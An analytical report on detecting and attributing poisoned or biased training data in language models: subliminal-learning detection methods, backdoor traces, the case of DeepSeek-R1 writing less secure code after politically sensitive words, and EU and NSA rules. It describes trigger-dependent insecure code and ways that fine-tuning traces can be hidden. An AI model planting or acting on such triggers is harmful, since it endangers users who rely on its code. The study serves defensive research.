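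Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that makes a dataset most probable. If a teacher with instruction s* wrote the data, the average training loss under any other instruction s is

L(s) = constant + average KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) ),

where x is a query, p is the model's distribution over answers, and KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when s equals s*. Checking every possible instruction is infeasible, so their method first finds a string of numbers that works like an instruction, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wording with the lowest loss. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the result named the teacher's favourite animal. Most rival methods never did.

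A recovered prompt can look like evidence of deliberate poisoning. One describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats", much like the instruction the researchers had used. But the method also recovered prompts, though less reliably, when the researchers had biased the teacher with a steering vector instead of an instruction. A recovered prompt describes a tendency in the data, so it would be a mistake to present one in an inquiry as an instruction someone gave.

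Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's parameters, without needing to know what it is. They have one teacher generate datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune the same base model on each. The teacher's trait should push the parameters in roughly the same direction every time. If Δ̄ is the average parameter change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, they estimate the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, which gives more weight to consistent directions than to large but variable ones. Exaggerating that direction makes the model mention the trait in unrelated answers, so a person can recognise it. In tests, this revealed the animal preferences. However, the calculation returns a direction even for a teacher with no hidden trait, and Egan and colleagues present it as a screening procedure.

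A simpler check compares the suspect data with data from a model known to be clean. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a classifier that only counted words perfectly separated a biased agent's sanitised records from those of the original model. The biased agent's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, against about 65 for the original model. However, the actions in the biased agent's records were, if anything, more cautious than the original model's, so the comparison could show that the sources differed but not what a student model would learn.

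### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. A common version scores an example z by

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where q is an instance of the behaviour, ∇L is the direction in parameter space that most increases the loss on an example, and H describes how the loss curves. A high score means that training on z should make q more probable. The method ignores what the text appears to be about, which makes it attractive for subliminal data.

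In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of data attribution on three open models and checked the rankings by training new students on parts of the data. For a Qwen model that had learned to prefer dogs, the 10% of tokens ranked highest by the best version reproduced the full effect. For elephants, the same version separated influential data from the rest much less clearly, and on OLMo, ranking whole examples hardly worked except for dogs. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide, but finding them requires comparison teachers with different biases, which a real investigator is unlikely to have.

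*Concept Influence* (2026) applies a similar check to emergent misalignment. It ranks examples from datasets such as insecure code and bad medical advice, then tests the ranking by retraining. If removing the top-ranked examples removes the behaviour, and removing the same number at random doesn't, those examples were responsible. This would tell an investigator which lists of numbers to ask about, but not why anyone had made them.

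### Reading the model instead

Sometimes investigators have the model but not its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using the first few words of random web pages as input. For a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on numbers, translating the difference into tokens produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 models, including some with emergent misalignment, an AI agent with access to such differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

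Inductive backdoors may be harder to find. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* identified internal features that several ordinary backdoors share, but those features did not capture the inductive one.

The traces of narrow fine-tuning are also easy to weaken. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well. An attacker might do this to hide what the model had learned, but a conscientious developer might do it to prevent overfitting. The presence or absence of a clear trace is therefore weak evidence of motive.

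## DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code after politically sensitive words

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. The company has not published the training data, so outsiders who notice odd behaviour in the model cannot check the data for a cause. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A government whose programmers use R1 would want to know whether somebody caused this deliberately.

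### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as cryptography and databases. Each task came with a system prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and had a varied ending, which might name a kind of organisation, a place or a group, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran R1 directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

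A second model, the judge, scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy against those scores. CrowdStrike doesn't say which scores counted as vulnerable, or whether the judge was shown the political words. If it was, it might have marked code for a Tibetan client more harshly. Otherwise, its mistakes would fall about equally on all configurations and tend to shrink the differences between them.

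With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. The increase of 8.2 percentage points is 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code, but it then gave a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the model's own parameters.

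In a follow-up test, the researchers included several of the sensitive terms in a request for a website. R1 built a working site for Uyghurs, but anyone could open its administration page. Each time they repeated the test, the site had severe flaws. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no figures for that comparison.

CrowdStrike advertises its security products on the page that reports the study, which is a reason to want its full results, though not to reject its numbers. The company published the rate of vulnerable code for only one of its 120 additions to the prompt. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad result and assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan settings were lower.

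### How much of the rise belongs to Tibet

*DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, on Slashdot, quotes a few more of CrowdStrike's figures, which The Washington Post had published that September. Requests involving industrial control systems were the riskiest kind even without mention of a political group, with flaws in 22.8% of answers. If the figures come from the same set of tests, as the matching 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong suggests, industrial control accounts for 3.8 points of the 8.2-point increase and Tibet for the other 4.4.

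Each configuration had 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 22.8% is 57 flawed answers and 27.2% is 68. A difference of 11 answers is a little more than one standard error, so chance would often produce it. The full rise from 19% to 27.2% is about 2.2 standard errors. If the political words had no effect, we would still expect about two of the 120 additions to show a rise at least that large.

CrowdStrike probably has much better evidence than the example it chose. Its list of modifiers gives exactly 121 configurations if it used each of the 13 named organisations on its own and combined the other modifiers freely. In that case, about 3,000 answers involved Tibet, enough to make even a three-point rise hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the sizes of those effects, name the other modifiers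 with significant effects or mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

The result was more striking when the prompt said that the Islamic State would run the industrial control system, with 42.1% of answers flawed. R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, which left fewer answers to score, but a gap of 19 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

### Four explanations and what they predict

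The published figures don't fit well with the theory that DeepSeek planted a backdoor, perhaps on government orders. If it had, one would expect the worst code to go to the targets that matter most to Beijing. Instead, the Islamic State got the worst code, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* notes that the safest code went to American clients, who would be far more valuable to Chinese intelligence. The Washington Post suggested that DeepSeek might want to win American customers first. That is possible, but if the backdoor theory can explain both unsafe and safe code for Americans, neither result is evidence for it.

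CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of other training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply politically, and the model may have come to associate certain names with something bad. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, although here the narrow training would concern politics and the unexpected damage would appear in code. If this explanation is right, R1 should write the worst code for the groups it refuses most often, and removing the political training should close the gap. The Islamic State had the highest published refusal rate and the worst code, which fits the first prediction, but one group is weak evidence. CrowdStrike did not test the second prediction.

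A shortage of training data could also be responsible. Programmers have published far less code for Tibetan organisations than for American ones, and what exists may be poor. In that case R1 should do equally badly for any place that rarely appears in code, and Western models trained on similar text should have the same weakness. CrowdStrike's list contains no obscure but politically neutral place, such as Bhutan, so its results can't show whether R1 does badly because a place is obscure or because it is politically sensitive. A shortage of data explains the Islamic State's figure less easily, since an industrial control system needs the same safeguards whoever runs it.

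*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, dismisses the training-data explanation, arguing that the vulnerabilities appeared only after R1 had finished reasoning. But CrowdStrike's report describes that sequence for refusals, not for insecure code.

The last possible explanation is chance. The number of security issues in a model's code varies a good deal even without a political cause, though CrowdStrike assumed that words irrelevant to a task would leave an unbiased model's code unchanged. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about users of different backgrounds and ran a security scanner on the code it wrote. The scanner flagged 48 issues for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for the others.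 The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, a larger relative rise than the one for Tibet, yet the researchers found no systematic pattern. If DeepSeek-R1's result is due to chance, the effect should vanish or move to different words when someone repeats the experiment.

### Attempts to repeat the result

CrowdStrike partly repeated its finding with a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. That model had much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. This makes it less likely that the R1 result was due to chance, though CrowdStrike again gives no figures. It also suggests that the tendency can pass to another model through training data, much as Tang and Yen's teachers passed on their attitudes to risk.

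*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes an outside test that gave R1 20 tasks five times each with two of the prominent triggers and a control. A model again judged the answers, and the triggers made no noticeable difference. The result was the same when the judge answered yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, and when a conventional code scanner replaced it on a set of 282 samples.

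The failed replication is weaker evidence than it looks, because R1's code was vulnerable 85% of the time even without a trigger, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's tests. A 43% relative increase from 85% is impossible because it would exceed 100%. The equivalent change in odds would raise the rate to about 90%, a difference of roughly one standard error with 100 answers per trigger. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replication team lacked a security background. Still, someone who tried four approaches found no effect, and the large difference in baselines shows that the results depend heavily on the tasks and the judge.

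Results for later models are mixed. In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to see the effect of saying in the prompt that the code was for an American government agency. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of deliberate flaws, but recommends banning Chinese models from government work. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

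The company's technical appendix gives reasons for caution. Refusals and other losses left only 1,016 scored runs for five models and 27 triggers, an average of fewer than eight per pairing. The appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", but its chart puts DeepSeek's refusal rate at 8%. A 5% change for DeepSeek's newer model is too small to mean much. Booz Allen did not publish separate vulnerability figures for Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

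The closest thing to a test of the side-effect explanation also concerns Qwen. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes an experiment by the company Hirundo, which asked a version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different customers, then attacked each service with working exploits rather than relying on a model's opinion of the code. Services for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one, and those for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets. A third gap appeared when the prompt asked for secure code. All three gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the model's parameters to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

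That is what one would expect if political training had caused the gaps. But the main comparisons used only 190 services per customer. If half of the Chinese contractor's services were hackable, a 19% increase would be less than two standard errors, and gaps that small can disappear in a second model by chance. Removing the political alignment could also have removed a planted trigger linked to it. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it has an interest in finding the gaps and closing them.

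Researchers could run the same test on R1 by giving CrowdStrike's 50 tasks to versions that answer questions the original censored. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have already made such versions by retraining or editing R1, with little loss of ability. A more precise test would turn down the internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies in a DeepSeek-R1 model. If that made the code for Tibetan clients more secure, political training would become a much better explanation than sparse training data.

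DeepSeek hasn't helped to settle the matter. It did not respond when The Washington Post asked about CrowdStrike's findings, and none of the four Chinese developers replied to Fox News about Booz Allen's. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China's government objected in October 2026 when the United States told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but the objection did not explain how the company trained R1.

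### How prior beliefs decide the verdict

VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek, "It built it. It shipped it." That is a fair comment on the refusals, which very probably result from deliberate training, but CrowdStrike gave no evidence that DeepSeek knew about the insecure code. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that he found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted the triggers described in Booz Allen's study. He said a side effect of political fine-tuning was more likely.

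Bayes' rule can show how two reasonable people might end up so far apart. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that an analyst considers only two explanations, planting and a side effect, and starts with odds of 1 to 10 for planting. A saboteur would probably want a stronger effect than the one for Tibet, so the analyst gives a rise this modest a probability of 0.1 if DeepSeek planted it and 0.4 if it is a side effect. Then

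odds after = (1/10) × (0.1/0.4) = 1/40.

The probability of planting falls from about 9% to just over 2%. A second analyst, who thinks Chinese companies routinely sabotage software for the state, starts with even odds. The same evidence gives

odds after = 1 × (0.1/0.4) = 1/4,

or a probability of 20%. Both analysts have become less suspicious, and they agree on what the evidence is worth, but one is still about eight times as likely as the other to think that DeepSeek did it. The difference comes entirely from what they believed about the company before they saw any code.

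They could also disagree about the 0.1. A careful saboteur might prefer a small effect because a large one would attract attention. An analyst with that view might set both probabilities at 0.4, in which case the study would not change the odds. The calculation also omits sparse data and chance as explanations. Including them would further lower the probability of planting.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

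Stronger evidence could outweigh these different starting points. If investigators found a document that was 1,000 times as likely if the behavior was planted as if it was a side effect, the first analyst's odds of planting would rise from 1:40 to 25:1 and the second's to 250:1, so both would be confident it was planted. Several kinds of evidence could shift the odds, but few could shift them that far.

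| Evidence | If someone planted the behaviour | If it is a side effect of political training |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Examples or rewards that favour weak code for certain users | Political training that never mentions code security |
| Earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | The gap appears when those examples or rewards come in | The gap grows along with political compliance |
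| Sharpness of the trigger | Chosen phrases work, and close equivalents may not | Anything with similar associations works to some degree |
| Benefit to the suspect | Flaws the suspect can use, in targets it cares about | Flaws of many kinds, including for groups of no interest to it |
| Models whose makers have no motive | No similar pattern | Similar patterns around other developers' taboos |

Training records are the most informative evidence and the hardest to get. They must exist in some form, and according to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires developers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, but foreign investigators have no right to that explanation. Checkpoints are partly available because DeepSeek has published the pretrained model it used to make R1. If that model already wrote worse code for Tibetan clients, the later political training could not be the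 whole cause, and sparse training data would be a more likely explanation.

An investigator could more easily test how specific the trigger is. They could replace "Tibet" with "Lhasa", its capital, or describe the region without naming it, and also try unpopular groups unrelated to China. R1's poor code for the Islamic State already suggests a broad association. But the trigger's breadth would not settle whether it was planted, because a saboteur can choose a broad trigger and careless training can produce a narrow one, as the recipes with fish showed.

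It is hard to tell from the published examples who would benefit from the flaws. R1 wrote passwords into the code and left out login checks, which are common mistakes that any hacker, including China's rivals, could exploit. A flaw that only its author knew how to use would be much more suspicious. If models from countries with no quarrel with Tibet showed a similar drop in code security after sensitive words, deliberate planting would be even less likely. CrowdStrike tested Western models but published only their baseline results and their general willingness to help Falun Gong.

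Refusal rates are a poor substitute for any of these tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested four generations of Alibaba's image-reading models and found that refusals fell while answers that favoured the government's account became more common. So a newer model that rarely refuses may have had as much political training as its predecessors.

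### When the suspect runs the training

DeepSeek controlled all of R1's training, while someone who seeds web pages controls only some of the training text. DeepSeek could have deliberately weakened the code through the examples it wrote, the answers it rewarded or the version it chose to release, so even a complete copy of the training text would not rule this out. R1's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek wanted, whereas a chatbot's false answer about Ukraine is not evidence of what the Pravda network wanted.

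The usual definition of poisoning also fits this case badly, because every developer chooses training data to change how its model behaves, and nobody calls ordinary fine-tuning poisoning. DeepSeek's conduct would be sabotage only if the company secretly intended to harm the people who use the code. Proof that DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse to help certain groups would not show that it intended harm through the insecure code.

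The Washington Post's report also raised the possibility that someone else had tampered with the coding projects from Tibet or Xinjiang used to train R1. That would be data poisoning in the ordinary sense, with DeepSeek as the victim.

DeepSeek has had a chance to learn of the problem since September 2025, and only it can check its own records. If it confirmed the effect and left it in later models, it would be knowingly supplying weaker code to some users, even if nobody had planned the effect. The 5% change in V4-Pro is too uncertain to show whether that has happened.

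Officials can also trigger such behaviour without mentioning politics. Heim pointed out to Fox News that coding agents read existing files, which often begin with a licence notice naming the agency that owns them. A ministry that wanted to use R1 could test the model on the ministry's own files, with and without those notices, and compare the number of flaws in the code it writes. The ministry wouldn't need to know what DeepSeek intended to do this.

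## How laws, security guidance and developers draw the line

Some rules about training data apply regardless of motive, because they depend only on what the data contains or what the model does. Others apply only to deliberate acts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has both kinds.

### Bias and poisoning in the AI Act

The Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help officials decide asylum claims. Article 10 treats bias as a matter of data quality and requires developers to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These duties don't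 depend on how a fault arose. A developer must deal with false reports in a dataset about asylum seekers' home countries whether a propagandist or a careless translator produced them.

The clause on bias covers less than the word ordinarily means. For example, a pro-Kremlin account of the war in Ukraine doesn't obviously endanger or discriminate against anyone. False claims in it would count as errors, but a set of accurate articles chosen to mislead would break the rules only if a regulator judged the set unrepresentative.

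Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act treats data poisoning as an attack. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their defences must cover attempts to manipulate training data. Calling poisoning an attack implies a purpose, as NIST's definition also does. But developers comply by building defences in advance, so nobody has to identify an attacker or prove a motive.

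Two of the cases fit this article badly. If DeepSeek deliberately weakened R1's code, it did so as the developer, not as a third party. Clock Tower X needed no permission to publish on its own websites, and it is unclear whether publishing pages for crawlers to collect counts as exploiting a vulnerability.

The 2024 text applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

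The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. A foreign ministry's briefing assistant might not qualify for that exclusion, but drafting briefings isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Many models that advise officials about other states therefore fall outside both articles.

Another provision may be more useful to such a ministry. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Pravda's English site, which has 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, would probably be large enough to appear. The ministry could use the list to help establish what a developer had collected, but not why anyone had published it.

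### What the security agencies group together

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published guidance on training data, *AI Data Security*, with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its chapter on "maliciously modified data" is broader than its title, with headings for statistical bias, missing metadata and unintended duplicates as well as adversarial attacks. Another heading is for inaccurate information, by which the agencies mean information that someone inserted intentionally. They call this a form of data poisoning.

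The agencies define bias separately in this chapter, without mentioning intent, so the chapter is not evidence that they regard bias as an attack. They note that accidental errors can also affect a system's security. They group these problems together because all of them can make a system unreliable. They advise removing inaccurate or misleading material as far as feasible, which a developer can do without first finding out who wrote it.

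Some of the recommended defences work only against tampering. The agencies warn that an attacker can poison a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses by buying lapsed domains on the list, which can cost as little as $60. They recommend storing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the content, for each item so that downloaders can discard any item that no longer matches its code. This would stop the attacker who bought the domains, but it would not remove an RT article that has stayed the same since RT published it.

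If there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" them. This should work better against a slant than against a backdoor, since extra clean text did not protect the models in the 250-document experiment, published five months after the guidance.

The guidance recommends trusting web-crawled data only if it appears on many different sites, because an attacker would then have to control many of them. The Pravda network already controls many sites, and material from Chinese newspapers that print the same government script would also pass this test. A developer who relied on agreement between sites would need to count independent publishers, which requires knowing who owns or directs each site.

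NSA and its partners offer one rule for recognising an attack. If a system's performance changes slowly, they think the cause is more likely to be data drift, the natural divergence between a system's inputs and its training data. If it changes abruptly, they think an attacker is more likely. The rule makes sense for a system with stable inputs, such as a spam filter. It would mislead an analyst who applied it to a chatbot that searches the news, because the outbreak of a war changes the inputs overnight and a propaganda network can add pages steadily for years.

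NIST sorts attacks on AI by the type of system and the attacker's objective, whereas *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts them by technical method. It merges five of NIST's categories, including backdoor and targeted poisoning, into one called data poisoning, so a defender doesn't have to guess the objective before choosing a category. But the guide covers only malicious acts, so it still excludes unintended bias.

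### How officials infer a foreign campaign

Agencies that investigate influence campaigns have to consider intent. The EU's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation and interference as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens political processes or values. The behaviour must be manipulative and carried out "in an intentional and coordinated manner", whether by states, private groups or their proxies.

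VIGINUM, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, works from four criteria in a 2021 decree:

- a foreign state or organisation is involved, directly or indirectly
- the content is plainly inaccurate or misleading
- its distribution is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate
- it could harm France's fundamental interests

Investigators can observe much of this from outside by counting posts, comparing their timing and finding accounts that share an operator. Such signs are good evidence that somebody meant to spread the material, because nobody posts thousands of articles a day on dozens of sites by accident. They are much weaker evidence of the intended audience. The Pravda network could satisfy all four criteria even if its operators never meant to influence chatbots.

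The EU's sanctions on the network's operators also leave that question open. The EU listed TigerWeb on 15 July 2025 under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), which concerns Russia's destabilising activities abroad. A listing freezes a company's assets in the EU and forbids anyone to provide it with money or other resources. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree unanimously to list anyone. It can list those who carry out, support or benefit from certain Russian government policies, including those that threaten a country's stability through information manipulation.

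The EU's official reason for listing TigerWeb is that the company operates the network VIGINUM calls Portal Kombat, which spreads pro-Russian content and targets Western countries. The EU concludes from this that TigerWeb is involved in carrying out Russian government policy, but names no client, payment or instruction. A draft of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) gives much the same reasoning for its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Neither entry mentions language models, so the EU penalised the operators without having to decide whether they were trying to influence chatbots.

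Other entries contain stronger and weaker evidence of purpose. According to the same draft, Aleksey Shavrov, a Russian military intelligence officer, told an associate which messages to spread and paid for the published articles. The Council of the European Union had to infer the intent of Dmitri Buimistru, a Moldovan television presenter, noting that he kept repeating claims that fact-checkers had debunked and that his messages matched those of other pro-Kremlin outlets. Matching messages could come from central direction, but people who share a political outlook also copy one another.

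The entry for Norebo, a Russian fishing company, relies on the fact that its ships loitered near critical infrastructure and military sites in ways that made little sense for fishing. The American Sunlight Project similarly argued that the Pravda sites made little sense as news sites for human readers. The argument is stronger for ships, because investigators know how other trawlers move. Nobody has published a survey of cheap automated news sites to compare Pravda with, so it is hard to say how unusual its faults are.

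### Sanctioning the operator and blocking the sites

TigerWeb's entry lists the company's own website but not the Pravda sites, and freezing a company's assets doesn't take its pages offline. In April 2026, DFRLab found that the network was still publishing on more than 150 sites in over 80 languages, and people in the EU could easily reach them. That February, twenty of the sites had reported a phone call in which Zelensky supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the front line was in a catastrophic state. The story came from the website of a local Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment, and the call probably never happened.

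The EU separately prohibits broadcasting the content of outlets such as RT. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) extended this prohibition on 23 April 2026 to outlets that mirror them. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) describes the mirrors as sites that spread the same content as banned outlets. The law firm Roschier's *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package* adds that copying an outlet's branding or infrastructure can also count as mirroring.

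The new rule is meant to stop people from getting around the ban, but an official can apply much of it by comparing two pages. An older clause in the same sanctions law prohibits taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in circumvention, which requires evidence of what someone knew and wanted.

The European Commission didn't name the Pravda network when it announced the rule, and the rule doesn't clearly cover it. According to DFRLab, the network's five largest sources include RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta, which the EU has banned, and TASS, which the EU has not itself sanctioned. The sites also copy many Telegram channels. Officials would have to decide how much banned material makes a mixed site a mirror. Member states would then have to block it, and DFRLab found that they don't always enforce EU sanctions.

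### How one developer filtered Russian propaganda

Developers can also use lists of banned outlets to choose training data. In March 2026 the Latvian company Tilde described doing this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers removed web domains that the EU or national regulators, such as Latvia's media council, had banned for spreading propaganda. When they examined the remaining Russian text, they still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material.

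They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They discarded the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The finished dataset still had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, nearly three times as many as it had of Ukrainian.

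The developers justify the filter by pointing out that Russian state media spread falsehoods online that then reach language models. That argument holds whether or not the propagandists were targeting language models. The second step was also reasonable, because the first relied on a list of domains, and such lists miss text copied to other sites, as Waight and colleagues found with official Chinese wording.

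However, a topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from opposition to it. Latent Dirichlet allocation sorts documents by vocabulary, and an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war uses many of the same words as RT's, so the filter probably removed both. It also discarded Russian writing about LGBT people regardless of its attitude to them, much of which Russian censors also want removed.

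Removing a topic can also create a data void in the training set. Suppose 100 slanted and 100 independent documents about an event remain after the domains have been blocked. If the topic filter removes 95% of each, five of each are left and the balance hasn't changed. But if another ten slanted documents get past the filter, the slanted share rises to 75%. Without the topic filter, the same ten would have raised it only to about 52%.

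The model can still learn about the war from its other languages, but its Russian answers would then depend more on what Ukrainians, Latvians and English speakers have written. Those accounts may well be more accurate than the ones Tilde removed, but they are slanted too. The filter applied only to Russian text, so a machine-translated Pravda article in Latvian would have passed unless its domain was on a list.

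The developers compared the base model on five benchmarks that test grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so the results wouldn't reveal a political slant. A better test would be to train two small models, one with the topic filter and one without, and ask both about the war in several languages. Kamińska and Klynina's unexpected result for a model adapted for Ukrainians is a reason to run this test.

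### When a model advises officials

The NSA calls its guidance critically relevant to organisations in the US Department of Defense, the defence industry and national-security systems that already use AI. It advises them to be cautious about any model whose developer can't give assurances about its training data, and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. A defence ministry could reject DeepSeek-R1 on this basis without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor, or about a disposition the model picked up from lists of numbers, can still honestly sign the certificate.

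A ministry deciding whether to keep a model needs to know how often the model is wrong and how much the errors cost. If qᵢ is the probability of an error in task i and cᵢ is its cost, the expected loss is

q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ.

This sum doesn't include motive, but motive can affect which tasks go wrong. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 briefings a year and gets ten of them wrong. An error causes a loss of 100 units in each of ten crucial briefings and one unit in each of the other 990. The expected loss is about 20 units if the errors fall at random, but 1,000 if a saboteur has aimed them at the crucial briefings.

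Errors can also cluster where they do the most harm even when nobody has sabotaged the model. Officials often need advice on fast-moving events in places that few reliable journalists can reach, where data voids are common. The ministry should therefore test the model on its most important subjects and not rely on an average score. If the model fails on those subjects, the ministry has enough reason to correct, restrict or replace it.

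Intent matters more once the ministry has found a fault, because an attacker may respond to a filter by changing domains or looking for another way in, which won't happen with an accidental slant. If an attack is plausible, the ministry should check other systems that use the same data and share its findings with allies. It should also save the model, training files and any retrieved pages before cleaning up, since deleting bad data can destroy evidence of who supplied it. The NSA and its partners recommend logging every change to a dataset in a signed record that can be added to but not rewritten, partly because this helps trace malicious changes.

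The guidance doesn't cover how to attribute an attack to a state. Under generally accepted rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. To accuse Russia of poisoning a ministry's model through TigerWeb, a government would need evidence of that relationship, evidence that the text entered the training data, and evidence that somebody published it to change models' output. Public evidence for the Pravda network falls short on all three points.

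A government can still act on a charge it can prove. The EU penalised TigerWeb for spreading pro-Russian content abroad, which anyone can check by looking at its sites. The United States can keep DeepSeek's products off civilian agencies' computers because it has no assurance about how the company trained them. But the government would need the company's training records, or a witness who had seen them, to call R1's insecure code sabotage.
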